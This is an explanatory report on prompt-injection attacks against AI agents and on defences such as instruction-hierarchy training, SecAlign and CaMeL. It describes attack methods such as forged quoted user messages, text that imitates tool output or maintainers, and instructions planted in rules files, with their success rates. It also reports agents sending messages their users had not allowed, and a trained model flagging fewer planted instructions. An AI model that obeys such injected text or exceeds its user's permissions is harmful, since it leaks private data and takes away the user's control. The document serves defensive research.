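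Executives routinely let an assistant read their mail and send replies. Nobody calls that a security flaw, because a competent assistant doesn't forward the mail to a stranger who asks for it in a letter. The same permissions are excessive for an AI agent only because the model is less reliable than a person. Calling cases like this application flaws means taking the model's weakness as given and expecting the builder to plan around it. If models became reliable enough, the same permissions would stop being a mistake without any change to the application.

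Users can also combine tools in ways that no builder chose. A user can connect one company's mail tool to an agent that already has another company's web tool, and each tool may be sound alone. Willison says that vendors can't protect people who mix tools in this way. In Hardy's terms, the user has added the licence, probably without knowing that it changed anything.

### A cause in the model and a remedy in the design

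David C takes both views in his post. He traces the cause to the model, which enforces no boundary between instructions and data, but he looks for the remedy mainly in the system's design, using ordinary code to limit what it can do. These views are compatible, just as engineers can blame a material for cracking in the cold and still expect a bridge's designer to allow for it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) goes further and treats defence against injection and control of permissions as one problem. It argues that filtering malicious text without limiting the agent's authority addresses a symptom, and that limiting authority without tracking the influence of untrusted text addresses only part of the cause. The itinerary shows why that tracking matters. Suppose the harness lets the assistant send a single message, and only to the partner. No stranger can receive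 the mail, but a stranger's message that the assistant reads while searching could still change the flight number it sends, and the partner would go to meet the wrong plane.

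## How far has training the model reduced these attacks?

If the flaw that allows these attacks is in the model, its developer should be able to fix it. Developers have been trying since at least 2024, mainly by training models to treat text from tools as information rather than instructions. Training has made the attacks harder but has not removed the flaw. Recent models resist injections much better than older ones, and the best resist them about ten times better than some competitors. But when researchers have let attackers study a defence and adapt to it, the attackers have nearly always succeeded.

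### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues described how OpenAI trained a model to prioritize messages by their role tags, from system messages down to tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the first training-based defence against injection. The OpenAI researchers traced injections to a fault in models, which often gave a stranger's text the same priority as a developer's instructions. But they also wrote that injections target applications, not models, so the paper contains both views.

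A model shouldn't ignore every lower-ranked instruction, because some are reasonable, such as a user asking a sales assistant to answer in Spanish. The researchers therefore trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. They split up requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. Where instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

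For indirect injection, The Instruction Hierarchy started from examples of a model browsing the web. A second model added instructions to the search results and was rewarded whenever they confused the first. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then trained to give the answer that fit the original results.

The trained model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also did better on kinds of attack left out of its training, including injections through tools other than browsing. But it refused more often on two sets of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers also simplified the problem by training the model to ignore all instructions found while browsing or using tools, even ones the user wanted it to follow. They expected that powerful attacks would still work.

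SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on inputs that contain an injected instruction. Each input has two answers, and training makes the one that does the user's task more likely and the one that follows the injection less likely. Meta's version starts from the company's open Llama models, so outside researchers can compare the trained model with the original.

Both methods need the harness to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged text will also trust an attacker's text if it arrives under a privileged tag. Even with correct tags, models partly judge a text's source by its style. Willison reports that Ye and colleagues rewrote attack texts to look less like the kind of text they were imitating. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen almost no change in meaning.

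### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this shows little, because a real attacker can find out how a defence works and write a new attack. Their group, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaking.

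The tests used four kinds of attacker. One followed gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Another was a language model that learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. A third kept the most promising attack texts and had a model produce variations on them. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people in an online competition.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, let through 2% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet planted instructions while they use tools. But 96% of attacks developed specifically against it succeeded. StruQ, an earlier method for the same kind of training, failed in every case tested, often because the attacker's text imitated a system prompt.

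Defences that didn't involve training the model did no better. For two that relied on prompting, one of which repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from about 1% to over 95%. Of four filters that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

Unlike a stranger writing to a mailbox, these attackers had a great deal of computing power, and their attacks on the filters used each filter's own confidence score as feedback. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken and didn't measure how much work it took, so their percentages aren't the odds that a real email succeeds. Still, the human competitors had only limited information and feedback, and they broke every defence they were tested on. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the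 people collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also gave little protection but training against new attacks optimised throughout the process helped. Their results are therefore strong evidence against training on fixed attacks, but weaker evidence against training in general.

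### The email that quoted its victim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) question the goal of this training in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, arguing that many attacks contain no order for a model to ignore. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether she did.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may pass. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. In their account, an injection gives the agent a false answer to one of these questions, usually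 about who authorised the action.

One study used 4,200 pairs of business emails written to an assistant that could send mail. The emails in a pair were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, for instance under company policy. In the other, the clause was neutral, for instance saying that an automated reply would be fine.

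They first ran two of Meta's injection detectors on the emails. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. These poor scores are unsurprising, because the researchers had deliberately left out the wording that such detectors are designed to flag. A detector given only the email also has no information about what the user has authorised.

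The next experiment compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its SecAlign version. In half of the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. In the other half, she asked it to reply.

| What the user asked for | Email | Llama sent mail | SecAlign sent mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A summary | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
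| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, which Meta had trained to resist injection, sent far more unauthorised mail than Llama, the model it came from. The false claim itself added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, so most of the unauthorised mail came from a general readiness to reply. The system prompt probably encouraged this, since it told the assistant to send mail without asking whenever that was appropriate. The experiment shows that SecAlign was worse than Llama at keeping to what its user had asked for, but it is weaker evidence on whether SecAlign was easier to deceive.

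Another test used about 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. Neither model sent any mail in response. But when the user asked the models to flag suspicious messages, Llama flagged 89.8% and SecAlign only 54.6%. It seems a model trained to disregard planted instructions may also stop mentioning them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised any mail. The original emails succeeded in only one scenario (0.67%). They then had another copy of the same model rewrite the emails, using feedback from a judge on how the assistant had reacted. They ran three separate series of up to 15 attempts for each scenario. The success rate rose to 96.7%, and in 61.4% of cases the attacker's first email was enough.

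The most effective trick forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it below the new one. The assistant had treated the plain claim of permission as coming from the sender, but it treated the same claim in a quoted reply as the user's own instruction. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

In this experiment, any call to the sending tool counted as a success, and most of the emails asked only for a routine confirmation. The assistant might have been more careful with a request for private correspondence. The attacker had also seen the assistant's system prompt. Even so, an attacker with at most 45 tries succeeded almost every time, whereas a test with fixed emails would have shown a risk of under 1%.

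When the researchers told the attacker to rely on persuasion and not forge anything, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases against the older GPT-5.2, though the attacker sometimes broke the rule by claiming that the user had consented.

Agents also exceeded their permissions when there was no attacker. In each of 100 email threads, a colleague asked the agent to do one task the user had allowed and to send an outsider a message the user hadn't allowed. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said outside messages needed her approval, the rate dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Models evidently differ a good deal in judgement, and a clear instruction from the user makes up for much of the difference.

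### When the real and the forged look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose the agent in the travel refund example cannot check whether the head of department approved the refund. It should act if she did, but not if an attacker made the approval up. The email is the same either way, so the agent must act with the same probability *p* in both cases.

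If the agent acts on such an email with probability *p*, it makes a mistake with probability *p* when the email is forged and 1 − *p* when it is genuine. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that acts on such emails 10% of the time falls for 10% of the forgeries and ignores 90% of the genuine ones.

The proof is sound but conditional. As the researchers say, it doesn't establish that such a pair of situations exists in any particular deployment, and a trustworthy check on the claim removes the problem. The proof also isn't specific to language models, since a human clerk who couldn't phone the head of department would face the same choice. The paper's title therefore overstates the result.

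The argument favours the application view of who is at fault. Better training can't supply a fact that the model has no access to, but a harness can. The forged quotation would have failed if the harness had searched the user's sent mail for the message. The builder could also make a rule that permission counts only when the user gives it to the assistant directly. The user could then no longer approve things by email, which is the trade-off the theorem predicts. Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, make a similar trade-off.

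Many failures in these experiments are still attributable to the model. When a user asks for a summary, a model can determine from the request alone that the user hasn't asked for a reply.

### Two models in two editors

Russell's comparison of Claude with Copilot couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the product around it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues came closer in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) by running the same two models in two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They planted 314 different instructions in files of coding rules, which developers often download from strangers, and asked each agent to tidy up a project according to the rules. An attack succeeded if the agent ran the command in the planted instruction.

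| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Claude was safer than Gemini in Cursor, but Gemini was safer in Copilot, so which model is more secure depends on the editor. The choice of editor also mattered more than the choice of model. Moving from Cursor to Copilot cut the attack success rate by 16.9 percentage points for Claude and 35.7 for Gemini, while the two models never differed by more than 11.1 points in the same editor.

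Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, so chance could explain much of the 7.7-point gap between the models in Cursor, but it is unlikely to explain the 35.7-point gap. They turned on automatic approval in both editors, so the confirmation prompt can't explain that gap either. Something else in the harness must account for it, perhaps the system prompt or the way the harness presents the rules file. Both products are closed, so the researchers couldn't determine which.

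The attack also came through a file that developers use to give the agent standing instructions. A model that ranks its sources properly has some reason to obey such a file, and the editor decides how much authority the file gets. The results might differ for text in an email or a web page.

These models are more than a year old, and newer comparisons don't separate the model's effect from the harness's as well. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models in Claude Code and two of OpenAI's in Codex. Attack success varied widely, but no model ran in both products, so the results can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible. Outside content rarely got an agent to rewrite its own memory files, but instructions already in those files could still steer it, as in the coding rules experiment.

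### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, compares several companies' models on one test of indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. The figures below are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
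|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's models therefore came first on a test it helped write, although the government partners make a rigged result less likely.

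This is the best evidence for the model view so far. If some developers can get the rate down to a tenth of their competitors', the rest can't excuse their models by saying that all language models behave this way. The difference also weakens NVIDIA's claim that users would learn nothing useful from a warning about one model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 an automated attacker built by OpenAI succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones, which came through emails, web pages or files. The gap suggests that OpenAI has made much more progress against attacks in the user's own messages than against those that arrive through tools, which matter most for agents.

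Results for one model can vary widely with what the agent does. According to Superalign, a website that reproduces figures from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, attackers never succeeded within 200 attempts against a coding agent with restricted tools. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. The attacks and tasks differed between the two kinds of agent, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer who knew only that a product ran on Opus 4.6 would know little about her risk.

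The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code with 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts against three of Anthropic's models succeeded. Those agents were running in auto mode, in which a separate classifier approves or blocks their actions, so the result reflects both the model and the harness.

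Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode, by his account about 80% of the time. He tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running a program that loaded a file from the archive. A reader pointed out to Willison that the agent never obeyed an instruction from the attacker, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Someone who controlled the files around the agent could still attack the user's computer, despite the perfect score on injection tests.

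### What a small rate means over many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |

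PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time in Anthropic's tests, and describes the risk as meaningful and the problem as unsolved. At that rate, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would probably succeed at least once. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would lower his chance to about one in ten, which is a large improvement but still poor protection for somebody's private mail.

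Real attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Presumably some tasks were much harder to attack than others, so repeating failed attacks on them achieved little. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

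The formula can also be far too optimistic, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. The success rate of the email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 rose from under 1% to 96.7% once the attacker could revise the emails, which no calculation from a fixed list of attacks would have predicted.

A score of zero has the same limits. If the true success rate were 0.42%, 720 independent attempts would all fail in about one test in 20. Trajectory Labs' result is therefore compatible with a rate that would give an attacker about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The roughly 6,000 failed attack emails to Irarrázaval's assistant are stronger evidence by this measure, and would put the rate below about 0.05%. But they all went to one assistant that held one secret, and its instructions forbade revealing it.

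The builder and the mail provider can partly limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Google suspended an account used in Irarrázaval's challenge because so many emails were arriving, and a harness could similarly stop processing mail from a sender whose messages keep looking like attacks. That would help a single user against a persistent attacker, but it would do much less against one who sends a single message to each of 100,000 people. If their assistants followed 0.2% of those messages, the attacker would get into about 200 mailboxes.

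## How far have application designs contained these attacks?

An attacker who writes to 100,000 assistants can count on some of them obeying. The application view holds that developers should build assistants so that obeying does little harm. Researchers have tested several such designs, and the best stop almost every attempt to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for, even when the model is easy to fool. However, agents built this way complete fewer of their ordinary tasks, and they can still act on false information planted by an attacker.

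### Three ingredients of a theft

Willison told developers in June 2025 that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content the attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant that can send mail has all three, because its inbox contains both private mail and mail from strangers.

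A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example was a connector for GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. An agent using it could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also open the user's private projects and publish proposed changes containing what it had found there.

Stealing data through an agent requires that the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. Willison says vendors have usually blocked the sending, presumably because users miss it least. But he thinks the ways to send data out are almost limitless, since an agent can use any web request, any image it loads or any link it gets the user to click.

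The test doesn't cover harms that involve no leak, such as an agent deleting files or paying the wrong person. Meta's Rule of Two is broader. It limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties, and the third property covers any change the agent makes as well as anything it sends. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called it the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection.

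### The inbox under the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary inbox assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it. Meta lists three ways to prevent this, each of which removes one of the assistant's properties.

| Property removed | Meta's suggestion | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Help with most of her mail, including the airline's |
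| Private data | Run the agent without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Help with her own inbox |
| Freedom to act | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a human has checked the draft | Time, whenever she writes to somebody new |

The first option can fail because a friend may forward a stranger's message. The second defeats the purpose of an email assistant. That leaves the third, so the user's approval is the main protection for any message to a new recipient.

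Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. The agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works when untrusted content and private data are in different places. In a mailbox they are mixed, so the agent can't finish with one before it starts on the other.

The rule covers only one session at a time. If an agent saves a stranger's text to its memory files, that text may reappear in the next session, when the agent has a different pair of properties.

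Some attacks need only two of the properties. Willison soon qualified his praise in a comment, objecting that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An attacker can use that combination to do damage without any private data. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, also said researchers had already shown attacks that work with two properties. The agent that reads security logs and stays silent about an intruder does its damage without sending or changing anything. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions and warns that it doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false statements in the agent's answers.

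### What a design can forbid

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent running on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and ask which narrower agents could. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle with different restrictions on the agent.

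In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so nothing a stranger wrote can reach it through a tool. A customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the password settings. An email assistant built this way could show the user the latest message but couldn't summarise it.

In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any tool output and can't add more afterward. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An attacker who planted text in a calendar entry can't add a second email or recipient, but can still change what the email says.

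The *map-reduce* pattern further restricts what a malicious file can do. Suppose the agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file, with no tools, and may return only yes or no. A second step gathers the files marked yes and sends them. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by planting a fake invoice.

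### A plan written before anyone reads the mail

Willison had proposed a more flexible design in April 2023, with two models. The planner can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The second model stores its results under a name, such as "summary 1", and the planner can tell the harness to display summary 1 without seeing the text itself.

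Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, and Willison (2025) acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user might ask her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The reading model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker. The plan is unchanged, but the attacker has changed a value it uses.

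The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), deals with both problems.

1. **Planning.** The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For Bob's document, the program would open the notes, extract the document's name and the address, fetch the document and send it.
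2. **Running.** An interpreter runs the program line by line. It is ordinary code, so a stranger's text can't persuade it of anything.
3. **Reading.** When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. **Tracking.** The interpreter records which values came from which others. Bob's address came from the notes, so it is no more trustworthy than they are. These records are what CaMeL calls capabilities. They are tags that show where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
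5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The policy might allow the assistant to open notes at any time, but to send mail only to trusted addresses. For any other address, the system can ask the user.

An ordinary agent loses track of where information came from once the model has read it. CaMeL tracks those sources in its interpreter, outside the model.

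When the user of a CaMeL email assistant asks for a summary of her new mail, the program fetches the messages, has the reading model summarise them and displays the result. No line in the program sends anything, so the stranger's paragraph can only spoil the summary. If she asks the assistant to forward a flight number to her partner, one line in the program sends a message to her partner's address. The stranger can't redirect that message, although he might get a wrong number into it.

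Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He particularly liked that it doesn't use another model to detect attacks, because he considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in application security. The reading model can also be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which keeps her mail private from the company that runs the planning model.

The DeepMind researchers said CaMeL had not solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update its policies, and users tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he had trouble thinking such policies through himself.

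### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support the claim about security, but they also show that agents complete substantially fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. Its automated attacker had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only whether it had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

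Defences that preserved more of the agent's usefulness gave up some protection. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls according to the user's request, lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and the attacker succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Filters did worse on both measures. PIGuard, which screens incoming text for injections, cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half. It blocked every attack from a fixed list, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Designs that isolate untrusted text are therefore not the only ones that reduce usefulness.

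Six rounds is a light test compared with the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. But CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it, unlike a filter, which relies on the attack's wording. Ma and colleagues expect rephrased injections to fail against CaMeL as long as its policies are correct.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including CaMeL co-designer Ilia Shumailov, ran CaMeL with no policies to measure the protection from the fixed plan alone. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent receives the user's request and hands parts of it to specialised agents, each with its own tools. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration.

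| Model | Tasks completed, no attack, no CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for the application view. Both configurations use the same model, so the fall from 36.1% to 0.5% must come from the design around it. Flash Lite's rate was low without CaMeL probably because the model was too weak to complete the attacker's tasks. It completed barely a quarter of its users' tasks.

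In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a builder using such a model could reasonably ask why she should accept CaMeL's drawbacks. But the researchers warn that they used a fixed set of attacks and that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks on GPT-5.5 did sometimes succeed.

The loss of capability is clearest on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where agents answer questions about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the planner fixed its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can make another call when a tool returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some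 runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal.

The planner also has to write code that handles output it hasn't seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. They consider this a small, one-time job for the builder.

These losses in usefulness were measured in runs without any attack, which matters because AgentDojo's measure of usefulness under attack can be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill. The injected text had replaced the payment details, so an agent that ignored the injection still couldn't pay.

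CaMeL tends to have smaller drawbacks with more capable models, which are better at anticipating what a program will need. The trend isn't entirely consistent, but it suggests that model developers can make this application fix more practical even if they never solve prompt injection.

### When one agent briefs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One took the user's request, another read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

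The first two agents wrote the same programs they would have written without the attack. But the coordinating agent put the summary into a plain-language request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore read the planted instruction as the user's own and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed the same data to the attacker.

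Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it occurs in every system of this type with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their main test worked this way. A recipient policy on the messaging agent might not have helped, because the attacker's address appeared to come from the user.

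Their remedy splits each request between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on anything a tool returned. The second holds everything else as named values that the receiving planner can use but not read. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and the score on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points.

This is the separation Willison wanted in 2022. Nobody has built it into a language model, but a builder can put it between two models, though only if she controls both. A user who connects two companies' agents through an ordinary text request could bring the problem back, even if each company had secured its own agent.

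### Do whatever the list says

CaMeL's planner needs a request it can turn into a plan. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests are complete, such as changing an address to one the user gives. Some name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying a particular bill. Others leave both the action and the details to outside content, such as doing everything on a web page's to-do list.

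Open requests were the most vulnerable. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of them, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. Filters also protected open requests less. The adaptive attacker beat PIGuard in 54.2% of open requests and 17.3% of complete ones. When the user has told the agent to follow a list, an injection can look like another item on it.

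Three of the designs that restrict an agent's actions held attacks to 11% or less in every group. Two of them, ROPE and DRIFT, share authors with *AutoDojo*, but Progent doesn't. Progent and DRIFT succeeded with open requests partly because, for many of these tasks, they allowed the agent only tools that read. This protects the agent from the attacker, but it also means the agent can read a to-do list without being able to act on it, so the user has to do the tasks herself.

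In email, an open request might be "answer anything that needs a reply". An application could handle part of this by drafting each reply from the incoming message alone and sending it only to the person who wrote that message. A stranger might then get a silly answer, but no private mail. But if a colleague asks for last month's sales figures, the reply needs data from elsewhere in the mailbox. Whether she may have the figures depends on who she is and why she is asking, and an attacker can forge her side of the conversation, as he could forge the approval in the travel refund example.

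### False facts in the right format

An attacker who can't make an agent follow their instructions may still be able to give it false information. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* by writing text that imitates the format of a tool's output. For example, an email tool returns each message with a sender, which the mail service supplies, and a body, which the sender writes. A stranger can format part of the body so that the model takes it for a second message from someone the user trusts. The agent then does what the user asked, but relies on the attacker's false information. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because models often accept malformed punctuation that ordinary software would reject.

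Choi and colleagues tried the technique on products in use and got browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click on things the attacker had chosen. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran an attacker's commands after he posted a comment that he had made to look like it came from a project's maintainer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

Defences that had let through between 0.0% and 0.7% of ordinary injections let through up to 50.0% of these attacks. CaMeL's normal mode didn't stop all of them, although a stricter mode did. If the reading model extracts a false value, a fixed plan doesn't help unless a policy checks that value before the agent uses it.

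CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism that the interpreter sometimes labels a result as trusted even when an untrusted value affected it by deciding which branch of the program ran.

The model misread who wrote the forged comment, but the harness's design contributed to the error. GitHub had supplied the real author as a separate piece of data, but the harness combined it with the comment in a single block of text and left the model to work out which was which. Ordinary code in the harness could have read the author's name directly and checked whether he was a maintainer before letting the agent run anything.

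### Lists, sandboxes and approval

Many agents also rely on controls that security teams have long used with people, such as lists of approved actions, sandboxes and manual approval. Fogel argued that all three can fail with agents.

An allowlist approves a command or website by name, regardless of who prompted the command or what data the agent puts into it. This is why some lists already contained everything the attacker needed. CaMeL's policies can distinguish a call that uses a trusted address from the same call with an address taken from a stranger's email, but this also makes them harder to write.

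A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can access. According to Fogel, some attacks used the agent's own output to redefine those limits. Builders can prevent this by setting the limits where the agent can't change them. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono that has the operating system enforce the limits from the moment the agent starts, so that the model can't override them. But sandboxes are often optional. OpenClaw, an agent that can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session, does so only if users turn the feature on, and OpenClaw's documentation describes the feature as "not a perfect security boundary". A sandbox would also do little for the email assistant, because the assistant does its damage through a mail service that it needs to access.

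Human approval is the usual fallback when other controls are insufficient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Experts can be inattentive too. Willison points to the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

Better design could make user approval more useful. An assistant that asks about every email trains its user to click yes automatically. An assistant that tracks where data came from could ask only when an address came from a stranger's message, and explain why. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that this kind of tracking may make human checks more efficient.

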